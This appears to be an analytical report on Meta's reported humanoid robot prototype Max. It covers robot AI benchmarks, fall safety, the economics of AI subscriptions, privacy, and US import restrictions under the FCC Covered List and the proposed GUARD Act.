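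Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90 percent for tasks in the training data and between 60 and 80 percent for new tasks or tasks new to a particular robot. In one experiment, the model succeeded 80 percent of the time at folding shirts on a large two-armed robot for which it had no laundry data. Ten expert teleoperators, also folding shirts on that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. Matching skilled people is impressive, but the people also failed about one time in five, so some of the difficulty probably lay in the robot's body or controls. This slightly weakens Andrew Bosworth's argument that software is the bottleneck.

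Simulated kitchens let researchers test many more tasks. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 365 everyday tasks in 2,500 virtual kitchens. Its standard test uses 50 of the tasks, including some that combine several skills in ways the robot has not practiced.

Scores on this test are low. *CheckVLA* (2026) reached 36.1 percent in July, the highest of the methods it compared. It uses a second model to check during a task whether the robot's actions are having the expected effect. It did especially well on multi-step tasks that were in its training data. In October *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reported an official score of 23.6 percent, or 354 successes in 1,500 attempts. That robot moved an object from the sink to the counter in 97 percent of attempts but failed every time at fetching toasted bread and arranging tea.

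In November, *SLA* (2026) used an easier set of 24 kitchen tasks. The model averaged 68.4 percent, but its results varied widely by task. It closed a drawer 97 percent of the time and turned off a faucet 94 percent of the time, but it set up a mug at the coffee machine only 25 percent of the time and turned off the stove only 23 percent. A robot with those scores is too unreliable to cook in a family's home.

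The simulated results probably understate what a well-funded company can do. On RoboCasa365, for example, the standard rules limit the robot's training to 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 tasks, and Figure and Meta can collect far more. A failure in a simulator also doesn't always mean a real robot would fail. The scores are most useful for showing which tasks are harder.

Using two hands is one clear difficulty. *Beyond Actions* (2026) reports success rates of about 62 percent for one-armed tasks and 37 percent for two-armed ones on DexJoCo, a manipulation benchmark. Housework often needs both hands, for instance to open a jar or put a pillow in its case.

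A robot needs more than a strong general-purpose AI model to do housework. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested leading models as robot controllers in October. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation tasks (42 percent), and Anthropic's Fable in 45. When told to sit on a target, Astra usually found it and got within 20 centimeters, but never sat down. Meta would probably have similar problems if it connected Muse to Max without training a model for the robot's movements.

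### What robots already do in homes

1X's NEO is the best-known humanoid for private homes, and people will do some of its work remotely. In July, Mielnik expected it to reach American homes at the end of 2026 and reported that it would not be fully autonomous at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). According to Salvador, 1X says that NEO will arrive with "basic autonomy" and that owners can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described it as a robot that works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

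These accounts can all be true if NEO does easy tasks alone and needs an operator for much of the rest. 1X does not seem to have published the share of chores, or of working hours, that its operators handle, which would be more useful to a buyer than any demonstration.

The most detailed independent trial of NEO is more than a year old. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot at 1X's offices in October 2025. Even with a person controlling it throughout, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, welcomed the new hands 1X has since given NEO but judged that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

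Robots that do a single job are further along. Physical Intelligence has published an account from a partner whose robots fold laundry for customers in homes and laundromats. Remote specialists can intervene when a robot gets stuck, and the partner uses the number of interventions as a measure of progress. A folding mistake ruins nothing, so the robot or a specialist can start again.

Companies' videos are a poor guide to how much their robots do alone. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the small AI site Token Runner tried to check ten videos by robot makers on October 28. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as autonomous, and a fourth was partly labeled. Five had no label, and the site could not check the tenth, from 1X.

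### What could happen if Max fell on someone?

A fall by Max could seriously injure a person. The energy it would release is *mgh*, where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is gravity and *h* is how far its center of mass drops. For Max's reported 48 kilograms and a drop of 0.75 meters, which is an assumption based on half its height, the energy is

48 × 9.81 × 0.75 ≈ 350 joules.

If Max toppled stiffly, like a pole, it would hit the floor with the same energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 3.6 meters. Its head would be moving at about 6.6 meters per second, or 24 kilometers per hour. A person underneath would absorb only part of the energy, and a robot that bent its knees or put out its arms would land more gently.

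A lighter robot is proportionally less dangerous if it falls. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) gives the manufacturer's figures for NEO as 1.68 meters and 30 kilograms, with a soft polymer structure under a fabric cover. Falling the same 0.75 meters, NEO would release about 220 joules, and its padding would spread the impact. The retellings of The Information's report mention no padding on Max.

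The risk of falling also means that switching off a walking robot, the usual way to make a machine safe, can be dangerous. A robot arm on a table stays more or less where it is when it loses power, but a walking robot collapses, perhaps onto the person whose presence triggered the stop. It needs a safer response, such as lowering itself to the floor under power, and this response has to work even when something else has failed.

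Current safety standards only partly cover humanoid robots in the home. The main international standard for home robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, before consumer humanoids. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards such as collisions, instability and battery faults. They must then remove these hazards by design where possible, add protective functions where they cannot, and tell users about the remaining risks. The standard has no detailed test for a machine that must keep balancing to stay upright.

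Other standards are for workplaces. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share space with workers, include 65 newtons of steady force on the face and 140 on the hand. In the earlier example, the soft joint setting pushed back with 17 newtons, which is within both limits, and the stiff one with 167, which exceeds both. In 2025 ISO was also developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Even a finished version would not settle what a robot in a kitchen has to do when a child runs up behind it.

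Brooks, who is among the most cautious on this point, advised people in his 2025 essay to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot. No one could follow that advice while sharing a small apartment with Max. Figure's trials in 30 homes suggest that engineers can manage this risk with staff present, but the published accounts do not seem to include how often the staff had to intervene or whether the robot ever fell.

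### How well does Max need to understand a home?

Sandle argues that Max must first learn to see, and gives the example of a robot that can fold laundry but trips over the laundry basket. A robot that recognizes the basket can still fall over it unless it also remembers that the basket is there once it is out of view, and plans its steps around it.

Memory is a weakness of current models. The π0.7 model receives at most six past frames from each camera, one second apart. That is enough to avoid wiping the same part of a table twice, but a robot needs a separate, lasting record of the home to know where someone left the car keys this morning, and it has to update that record whenever a person moves something.

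Housework also depends on facts that are hard to see. A shirt on a chair may be dirty or ready to wear tomorrow, and someone may still want the glass of water on a bedside table. Better cameras would not help much in either case, so the robot has to learn the household's habits or ask someone.

Meta's work on headsets should help with some of this, but Sandle's emphasis on perception may be too narrow. The simulated robots that failed to turn off a stove had to find the knob and turn it correctly, and the scores alone don't show which part went wrong. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review concluded in October that humanoids remain far from general-purpose, with researchers pointing to problems with data and reliability.

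### The case that progress is fast

The case for rapid progress rests mainly on data. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, calls the ability to work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics" and posted four hours of video from the rented homes (Adcock, 2026). Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index, its own collection of human behavior recordings. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. The hundred teleoperated robots in the earlier illustration would need about three months to collect what Index gains in a day.

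More data also seems to improve performance predictably. According to 爱范儿, Figure's robot improved steadily as the company added pretraining data, much as language models improve with more text. If that continues, a company with enough recordings, perhaps including Meta with its camera glasses, could improve its robots by spending more money and time.

The most widely quoted number, Figure's advertised rise from 9 to 56 percent, is weaker evidence. It compares two models in the same experiment, one with pretraining on Index and one without, and doesn't measure progress over time. The model without this pretraining also started from random parameters, whereas Helix 02 had started from an existing vision-language model, so the comparison probably overstates the pretraining's value relative to a realistic alternative.

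Helix 02 is a more informative comparison because it needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much chore-specific data. A company cannot send engineers to record training data in every customer's house, so working without that data removes an obstacle to selling home robots.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could load the air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those spoken steps to train the model that picks each step, and the robot did about as well without the person. This shortcut might one day let owners teach a robot new chores without teleoperation.

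Reliability could still take years. For the robot to put away all 14 toys 95 percent of the time, its success rate per toy would have to rise from about 94 percent to 99.6 percent. Its failure rate would have to fall about 17-fold, which means halving roughly four times. That would take about two years if the rate halved every six months, or about four years if it halved once a year. Nobody has published enough comparable tests to show which pace is more realistic, and Meta would have to start from whatever Max can do now.

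## Could a household robot be a way to sell AI subscriptions?

A household robot could help Meta sell AI subscriptions, but the Muse agent's current prices are far too low to cover the cost of one. At $20 a month, a subscriber would take 83 years to pay the $20,000 that 1X charges for NEO. Meta would have to charge much more for a robot than for the agent alone, and few people would pay that unless the robot did a lot of useful work.

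### Who reads Max this way?

The main commentary is Lance Ulanoff's TechRadar opinion piece of November 3, 2026, which argues that home robots will "essentially be Trojan horses" for increasingly unpopular AI systems. He thinks AI companies desperately need consumers to adopt these systems to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending. He applies the argument to Meta, Tesla, Figure, Unitree, 1X and Boston Dynamics, and finds the motive stated most plainly in the reported description of Max as a physical embodiment of Muse.

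Ulanoff has no apparent investment in Meta, though TechRadar discloses that it may earn commissions when readers buy products through its links. His argument gives a reason to suspect that selling AI subscriptions is one of Meta's motives for building a household robot, but it is not evidence that Meta plans to sell them this way.

*Meta, Yeni Bir İnsansı Robot Üzerinde Çalışıyor*, on the Turkish technology site Webtekno, goes further, saying that Meta's robot plan aims to tie consumers to monthly subscriptions. The article is so similar to Ulanoff's that it probably adds no independent evidence.

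Meta has not publicly described a household robot as a way to sell AI subscriptions. *Introducing Muse* (2026), its launch announcement for the agent, lists AI glasses as an upcoming device but does not mention robots.

Commentary for investors is more restrained. BigGo ファイナンス expects the Max report to have little short-term effect on Meta's finances and sees its focus on software as the more important signal. *Evercore Reiterates Outperform Rating on Meta*, published by the trading broker TMGM, says the research arm of the investment bank Evercore thinks Meta's new subscriptions could modestly raise revenue in the near term. That forecast is not about robots, and TMGM and Evercore both do business with people who trade shares.

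The case for a robot subscription depends on four claims: Meta has an agent many people use, the agent would be worth more if it could act in the home, Meta could sell the hardware near cost or rent it out, and monthly fees would cover the rest.

### How many people pay for Muse?

Meta launched the Muse agent in the United States on September 8, 2026. Zuckerberg told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press, 2026), about a month and a half after the launch (*Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*, Global News, 2026).

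Most of these people probably pay nothing. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists the paid plans as Power ($20 a month) and Maximum ($100 a month), and reports that Meta expects most users to stay on the free tier. Meta does not seem to have published how many subscribers it has. If 5 percent of the 10 million paid $20 a month, they would bring in $120 million a year. Meta took in that amount roughly every four hours in the third quarter, when its total revenue was $64.6 billion.

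Meta clearly wants subscription revenue. *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta One plans cost from $2.99 to $499 a month. In November, Meta let Muse phone American businesses, but only for paying users, according to *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026). A robot that washes dishes would fit the same pattern, in which Meta gives away the basic agent and charges for some of what it can do.

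### Would an agent be worth more with a body?

Zuckerberg described using an AI agent at home in an August essay quoted by Fortune (2026). He wrote that it monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives feedback, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter.

All of this needs only a camera, a microphone and a speaker, which Meta can put in glasses or a small screen for a few hundred dollars. A robot could also fetch the flour and wash the baking tray afterwards. Its extra value therefore depends on how well it does housework, and even Figure's robot failed at simple chores almost half the time.

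A household robot would also compete with human cleaners. If a cleaner charges $40 an hour, which is a guess, $499 a month buys about 12 hours of cleaning. The cleaner can already handle stairs and wineglasses, and can fold towels without anyone having to check.

A robot has some advantages over a cleaner, however. It could spend all afternoon slowly picking things up, and it would be available at three in the morning. For someone who cannot bend down to retrieve a dropped phone, a robot that reliably did just that might be worth more than a weekly clean. Meta could find customers for a limited robot among older and disabled people, though they would be more likely to be hurt if it fell on them.

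### Has Meta sold hardware near cost before?

Meta has often kept its hardware cheap to attract users. In an October 2021 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that the company planned to sell its devices at cost or subsidize them. The Quest 2 headset had launched at $299 a year earlier. Meta raised the headset's price by $100 in 2022, citing higher costs, so there was a limit to the losses it would accept.

Its smart glasses have also been fairly affordable. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses started at $299 in 2023, and a model with a display cost $799 in 2025. The Quest Pro headset was an exception. It launched at $1,500 in October 2022, and Meta cut the price to $1,000 within five months, which does not suggest strong demand for expensive Meta hardware.

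Meta's newest device, the Muse Charm, partly resembles what Ulanoff fears. It is a small AI gadget that can hang on a key ring. *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299* (Hale, 2026) reports that the price includes 12 months of Verizon 5G and that Meta has published no price for the second year. Buyers may therefore face a recurring charge without yet knowing how much it will be. But that charge would be for a mobile connection, so the Charm is weak evidence of how Meta would charge for AI in a robot.

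Subsidizing robots would be far more expensive than subsidizing headsets. Losing $100 on each of a million headsets would cost Meta $100 million, while selling a million $20,000 robots at half price would cost it $10 billion. Renting avoids this loss only if customers keep paying long enough.

### A worked example: 1X NEO

NEO's prices show how long that might be. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026), updated in late October, lists the robot at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. In *Meta buys a humanoid brain*, Mossalgue (2026) gave a similar purchase price in May and also expected a subscription.

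At $499 a month, rent adds up to the $20,000 purchase price after about 40 months, so a customer who expects to keep the robot for less time than that would pay less by renting. With interest at 5 percent a year, the two options cost the same after about 44 months. Renting also protects the customer from owning an outdated robot, which matters when the technology is improving quickly.

The company renting out the robot has to recover its cost from whatever remains of the fee after running expenses. The number of months this takes is

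*n* = *C* / (*f* − *r* − *hw*),

where *C* is the cost of the robot, *f* the monthly fee, *r* the monthly cost of repairs and support, *h* the hours of teleoperation per month and *w* the cost of an operator's hour.

1X does not seem to have published these costs, so the following figures are assumptions. Repairs cost 10 percent of the purchase price per year, or $167 a month. Customer support and computing cost another $30 a month, and an operator costs $20 an hour. Since 1X's cost of building a NEO is also unknown, the table shows results for both $20,000 and $10,000.

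| Monthly expenses | Left from $499 | Months to recover $20,000 | Months to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $499 | 40 | 20 |
| Repairs, support and computing | $302 | 66 | 33 |
| The same, plus 1 hour of teleoperation a week | $215 | 93 | 46 |
| The same, plus 2 hours of teleoperation a week | $129 | 155 | 78 |

About half an hour of teleoperation a day would use up the whole fee. At the pace of the 2025 trial of NEO, an operator would load about 18 items into a dishwasher in that time, which is not much help from a robot that is supposed to do housework every day.

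Operators could cost more than this, because people will want help at similar times, such as after dinner. If operators spend half their paid time waiting for calls, each hour of help costs $40. A company could hire people in countries with lower wages, but the connection delay grows with distance, which makes fragile objects harder to handle. It could also have one person watch several robots and step in only when one gets stuck, which works if the robots rarely get stuck at the same time.

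Customers who leave early are another risk. Someone who cancels after a year has paid $5,988, and the company gets back a used robot that it has to clean, repair and place with another customer. The company could require a longer contract, but then fewer people would try the robot.

Running the agent itself might be cheap by comparison. A robot that worked four hours a day and consulted Muse every five seconds, using 2,000 tokens each time, would use about 40 million tokens a week. Owen reports that the $20 plan includes 500 million. A model that processed continuous video could use many more tokens, and Meta may not count a robot's tokens the same way, but computing is probably a smaller obstacle than repairs and operators.

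Muse's existing fees seem to be meant for computing. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the subscriptions help cover the compute costs of heavy users, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said he plans to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and hopes for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Cheaper computing would help Meta's margins on the agent, but it would not reduce the cost of repairing a robot.

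Meta could also earn commissions on purchases made through an agent. Muse has no advertising, but Wang told Axios that the company was exploring commerce. A robot could, for example, order more detergent when the household is running low. If the household spent $200 a month through the robot and Meta received 5 percent, Meta would earn $10 a month, enough to pay for half an hour of teleoperation.

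### Would people let a Meta robot into their homes?

Privacy could be a serious commercial obstacle, because a household robot needs cameras to work and will carry them into bedrooms and bathrooms. Owners could keep it out of those rooms, but then it couldn't do chores there, such as making the bed.

Meta starts with a poor reputation. The National (2026) notes that critics have faulted the company's earlier products for lacking the safety, security and privacy it promises for Muse. *Zuckerberg’s AI Minion Is Ready to Twerk For Your Personal Data* (Strange, 2026), from an opinion newsletter, uses the nickname "Pervert Glasses" when covering Meta's devices. A columnist's joke is weak evidence of what buyers think, and there seems to be no published survey on whether people would accept a robot from Meta.

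Teleoperation makes the problem worse. In July, *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, an episode from the consumer-technology site Komando.com, warned that a household robot's fine print may allow a person to look through its cameras. MIT Technology Review had already reported in 2022 that contractors labeling data from test versions of iRobot's vacuums shared private images online, including one of a woman on a toilet. The testers had agreed to let iRobot collect images, but surely not to have them shared online.

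Meta has better answers on privacy for Muse than it had for many earlier products. The company says it does not share users' conversations with its advertising systems and lets users opt out of having their interactions used for training. It has also promised a version later in 2026 that encrypts the agent's whole virtual computer with a key only the user holds.

Encryption would be harder to use with a teleoperated robot, since an operator has to see the floor to pick up a sock. Meta could ask the owner to unlock the cameras for one session at a time, which would protect the rest of the recordings. 1X has said it can blur people in the operator's view and let owners mark areas as off limits. These measures would help, but an owner's consent does not cover a babysitter or a visiting friend, who may not know that anyone is watching.

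Meta's own interests also conflict, because strict privacy settings would give it fewer of the home recordings that would be valuable for training its robots. Meta could offer a cheaper plan to people who share their recordings, though this would leave poorer households with less privacy.

People often accept cameras when a product is useful enough. Many already own video doorbells and robot vacuums with cameras, and Meta has sold millions of camera glasses. Distrust of Meta would probably slow sales of its robot rather than prevent them, but it gives 1X or Apple an advantage if they can offer similar abilities.

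### Can Meta afford it, and would licensing pay better?

A later robot could still come with a subscription, so Meta's statement that it has no plan to sell the current prototypes is only a weak objection.

The losses at Reality Labs, which houses Meta's humanoid team, are a stronger reason. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the division lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million, or more than $9 for every dollar it took in. Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. In the third quarter of 2025, it lost $4.4 billion, according to Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings*.

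Meta can afford these losses. It made a net profit of $9.86 billion in the same quarter, even after a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement. But Meta wants its hardware division to lose less next year, which makes it less likely to subsidize expensive robots. A July article in Fortune (2026) also describes pressure from investors to show returns on AI spending.

Robot subscriptions could not fix this quickly. To bring in $15 billion a year at $499 a month, before paying for repairs or operators, Meta would need to rent out about 2.5 million robots, well over 100 times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. 1X's new factory can make 10,000 NEOs in its first year, Mossalgue reports, and renting out all of them would bring in about $60 million a year.

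Licensing software to other robot makers, the goal PhoneArena describes, would bring in less per robot but require much less capital. If Meta charged $50 a month for software on 100,000 robots, it would also receive $60 million a year, and the manufacturers would pay for the bodies and most of the repairs. Buying 100,000 robots to rent out would cost Meta $1 billion even at $10,000 each. Licensing would also leave each manufacturer to deal with US restrictions on foreign-made robots.

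Meta could combine licensing with subscriptions. A manufacturer could sell the robot and the buyer could pay Meta monthly for Muse, so the "Trojan horse" could be another company's robot. But robot makers want recurring fees too. 1X already charges one, and it would have little reason to let Meta collect the fee unless Muse made its robots much more useful.

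## Could Max be imported or sold in the United States?

Meta can probably import a small number of Max robots for testing, but it almost certainly could not sell them in the United States today. A new robot made in Shanghai needs special approval from the Pentagon, and there is no public evidence that Meta or Fourier has applied for it. The rule took effect on July 28, 2026, probably while the two companies were still building the first prototype.

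### What the FCC decided in July

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates devices that use radio waves, including almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Companies need its authorization to import, market or sell most electronic devices in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot receive a new authorization because national security agencies have judged it too risky.

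The first entries, in March 2021, named Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and then consumer routers. On July 28 it added power inverters and "advanced robotic devices", a category that includes humanoids. The FCC cannot make such additions on its own, and it acted on a formal determination that an interagency group convened by the White House had sent the day before.

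The FCC (2026) quotes two risks from that determination in its public notice. Reliance on foreign-made robots could disrupt the US economy and national security if the supply failed, and the robots' network connections could endanger critical infrastructure and people. According to the determination, hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots".

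The law firm Sidley's analysis, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), reports that the evidence cited in the determination includes a security flaw discovered in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots.

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the decision still allows stores to import and sell models that already had authorization, owners to keep using the robots they have, and federal agencies to buy foreign robots. A separate waiver lets authorized robots receive security updates until at least January 1, 2029.

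The exception for authorized models does not seem to cover Max. According to Sidley, a robot that a company had developed or even stocked before July 28 is not exempt if it still lacked authorization. No one has reported that Max had authorization. If the three-month build ended just before the August showing, Max was not finished when the rule changed.

Meta could not easily use an older authorization either. Even if the FCC had authorized an earlier Fourier humanoid, Max's body is reportedly different, and the waiver for updates does not cover hardware changes. A company can request a separate hardware waiver, but Cooley (2026), another law firm, advises that the changes should not improve the product's performance or help the company market it as a distinct model, and Max would fail both conditions.

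Renting the robot out would not avoid the problem, because the FCC's definition of marketing includes leasing. That rules out renting it by the month, as 1X does with NEO for $499, unless the robot is legal to sell.

Work on Max 2 reportedly began in September, when Meta must have known about the ban. The timing fits Meta's statement that the prototypes are for research. It would also fit a plan to develop the robot in Shanghai and manufacture a later version elsewhere.

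### Does Max fit the legal definition?

Max almost certainly counts as an advanced robotic device. A robot must meet every part of the definition, which the law firm Steptoe reproduces in full.

| Part of the definition | What is known about Max | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on the ground | A humanoid with shoes; Max 2 is to get sensors for stairs | Implied by the reports |
| Works at a distance from its operator, following commands or sensor data | Meant to recognize voices from five meters and gestures from three | Reported as an aim |
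| Weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock | About 48 kg (106 pounds) | Reported |
| Has a sensor that perceives its surroundings | Cameras | Reported |
| Has a network link of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction | Nothing published | Assumed |
| Has software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation | A platform for motion control | Reported, but details missing |

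The network link is the only part of the definition that no reporting confirms, but it is a safe assumption. Wired connections count as well as wireless ones, and 200 kilobits per second is too slow for clear live video. Jetson Thor supports networking many times faster than that. Meta could avoid the definition by removing all the network hardware, but the robot could then no longer reach Muse in the cloud.

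It makes no legal difference whether Max acts on its own or a person teleoperates it, because the definition covers both robots that follow commands and robots that respond to their sensors. Running the AI somewhere else would not take Max outside the definition either, because it includes software that runs remotely and specifically mentions AI model weights.

Drones, road vehicles, fixed industrial arms and medical devices are among the machines excluded. The medical exclusion may cover Fourier's rehabilitation exoskeletons. It would cover a household robot only if US law classed the robot as a medical device, and a robot that folds towels for an older person is probably not one.

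The FCC seems to read the definition broadly. Its August 20 guidance update left the definition of a robot unchanged, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), but clarified that warehouse vehicles may be covered even if they only follow fixed paths. A walking robot with a face and hands fits the definition much more clearly than such a vehicle does.

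### Is Max "foreign-produced"?

Max is foreign-produced if Fourier built it in Shanghai, as the reports imply. The FCC uses the test for a domestic end product from the federal purchasing rules, which requires that a robot be manufactured in the United States and that domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent for items delivered from 2029.

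The company's nationality is irrelevant, so Meta being American does not help. A robot made in Germany by a German company would also be foreign-produced.

If *D* is the cost of the domestic components and *F* the cost of the foreign ones, the cost requirement is

*D* / (*D* + *F*) > 0.65.

A robot with $20,000 of parts therefore needs more than $13,000 of domestic ones, or more than $15,000 from 2029.

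If Meta assembled such a robot in California but kept $14,000 of Chinese motors, gearboxes and hands, the domestic share would be only 30 percent, even if every other part were American. To exceed the required 65 percent without replacing any Chinese parts, the robot would need more than $26,000 of American ones (14,000 × 0.65 ÷ 0.35), raising the total cost of its parts from $20,000 to more than $40,000.

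Replacing Chinese parts is more realistic. Because the test goes by cost, expensive American parts count for more than cheap ones. If all $20,000 of parts are Chinese at first and the American equivalents cost twice as much, Meta would have to replace about 48 percent of the parts by original value, rather than 65 percent, and the total parts cost would rise to about $29,600. To meet the 2029 threshold, it would have to replace 60 percent, and the total would rise to $32,000.

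The doubling is only an assumption, and Morgan Stanley's estimates for Tesla's Optimus suggest the real difference could be larger. American suppliers would also have to be able to deliver the parts, and even Matic's much simpler cleaning robots were still below the threshold in October.

American design doesn't count toward the 65 percent threshold. Jetson Thor would be a domestic component only if Nvidia had it made in the United States, and Meta's engineering and software would not make a Shanghai-built robot domestic. According to Sidley, parts from allied countries also count as foreign, so Japanese gearboxes might reduce Meta's dependence on China but would not bring the robot closer to the threshold.

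Lawyers disagree on whether assembly in the United States could be enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the purchasing rules waive the component test for commercially available off-the-shelf products. If that waiver applies here, Meta might only need to assemble Chinese parts in an American factory.

Meta probably could not rely on this. Under the purchasing rules, "off-the-shelf" products are those already sold in substantial quantities, and a new robot has no sales. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) cites FCC guidance under which a robot qualifies only if its US-made components exceed the threshold. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) warns that a robot assembled in the United States from foreign parts could still count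 as foreign-produced.

A robot that passed would not be on the Covered List, so Meta would need only the ordinary FCC authorization and would not depend on an exemption that could expire.

### Could the Pentagon approve it?

The other way to sell a new foreign-produced robot is to get a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular robot or class of robots from the Covered List. Only the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, can grant one for robots, though the Department of Homeland Security can also grant them for routers and power inverters.

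The application is demanding. Steptoe lists what a company has to provide, including:

- everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company, the nationality of its directors, and any ownership, financing or support from a foreign government
- a detailed list of parts, with the country of origin of each component and of the robot's design and software
- an explanation of why the company does not make the robot in the United States
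- a plan with dates for moving manufacturing there, including the money it will invest over the next one to five years and the number of people it expects to hire.

Cooley expects companies to report their progress on the plan every quarter, and a company that violates the terms can lose its approval and be unable to apply again.

An application for a Fourier robot would have obvious weaknesses. Fourier has investors linked to local governments in China and has taken on national research projects. Under the published guidance, these ties would not automatically disqualify the application. But the Pentagon would judge both the security risk and the supply chain, and Meta was attracted to Fourier mainly by its access to Chinese parts and manufacturing.

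The law firm Morrison Foerster predicts that a product that relies significantly on a Chinese supply chain is "highly unlikely" to win approval, even if the company promises to build factories in the United States. This fits the record so far, since most companies that have won approval for other kinds of product have been from the United States or its allies.

At least four robots have received approval, all of them lawn mowers from Husqvarna, a company in Sweden, which is a NATO member. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the FCC announced the approvals on September 9. They show that the process works and can be quick, but approval of an ally's lawn mower is a poor guide to how the Pentagon would treat a Chinese-built humanoid with cameras in a family's bedroom. No humanoid seems to have received approval by early December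 2026.

Companies must also apply by January 1, 2028, and according to Sidley, missing that deadline closes this route entirely. Meta would need to settle its list of parts within about 13 months, though it says it has no current plan to sell the robot. It could in principle finish the body by then and keep improving the AI, but it would be committing money to an American factory before knowing whether the robot could do housework.

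The government could extend the deadline for robots or close the route sooner. It exempted some drones within weeks of listing them, and it narrowed the entry for power inverters after less than a month.

### Can Meta import prototypes for testing?

FCC rules let a company import up to 4,000 units of each unauthorized device model for testing, evaluation and product development, or more with written permission. The company may not market these devices or offer them for sale, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile.

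This exception seems to include robots on the Covered List. But in a July 22 proposal, the FCC called this a loophole, acknowledging that its import conditions "do not distinguish" between covered and other equipment. It proposed limiting imports of covered equipment to 40 units per model, unless the head of its engineering office approves more. The proposal would also stop companies from importing covered products to find out whether they are suitable for marketing, since companies would not be allowed to market them anyway.

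The FCC took comments on the proposal until September 21, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*, and does not seem to have adopted it since, so the limit still appears to be 4,000.

Forty robots would probably be enough for the research Meta has described. Meta could put one in each of 30 homes, the number Figure used for its tests. Max and Max 2 would presumably have separate limits because they are different models. Forty would be too few if Meta wanted a hundred teleoperated robots to collect training data, but it could keep those robots in China or use another company's robots that the FCC had already authorized.

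Even if Meta could import Max, it might not be allowed to use the robot everywhere. Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) warns research organizations that a separate rule generally prohibits operating radio devices without authorization, with limited exceptions. Meta's lawyers would have to check each planned use, and a trial with volunteers in their own homes would probably need more care than one in Meta's laboratory.

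It is unclear whether a Max has ever been in the United States, since the secondhand reports do not seem to give the location of the August summit. Showing the robot to employees would not in itself break the ban on marketing, which covers selling, leasing and advertising. If Meta brought one over for research, the published rules give no obvious reason to think it acted illegally.

### The GUARD Act and the Pentagon's list

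A bill in Congress could affect Meta more directly than the FCC's decision. Representatives John Moolenaar, Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan introduced the GUARD Act (H.R. 9129) on June 3, 2026. It would give a national security agency one year to decide whether humanoid and four-legged robots from certain companies pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency missed the deadline, the FCC would have to put all of those robots on the Covered List.

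The FCC's current test depends on where a robot comes from, so a Fourier robot built in Ohio from American parts would pass. The GUARD Act, a bill that applies based on who makes or provides the robot, would still cover it because Fourier has its headquarters in China.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (2026) defines "covered foreign entity" very broadly, including any company that has a joint venture or "a technology sharing or licensing agreement" with a Chinese company. If Meta's arrangement with Fourier is such an agreement, Meta could itself become a covered entity.

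This would be a serious problem for Meta, because the bill covers software that controls humanoids as well as the robots themselves. The partnership produced a few prototypes, but it could then put at risk Meta's plan for a much larger business licensing software to other robot makers, even if those companies built their robots in the United States.

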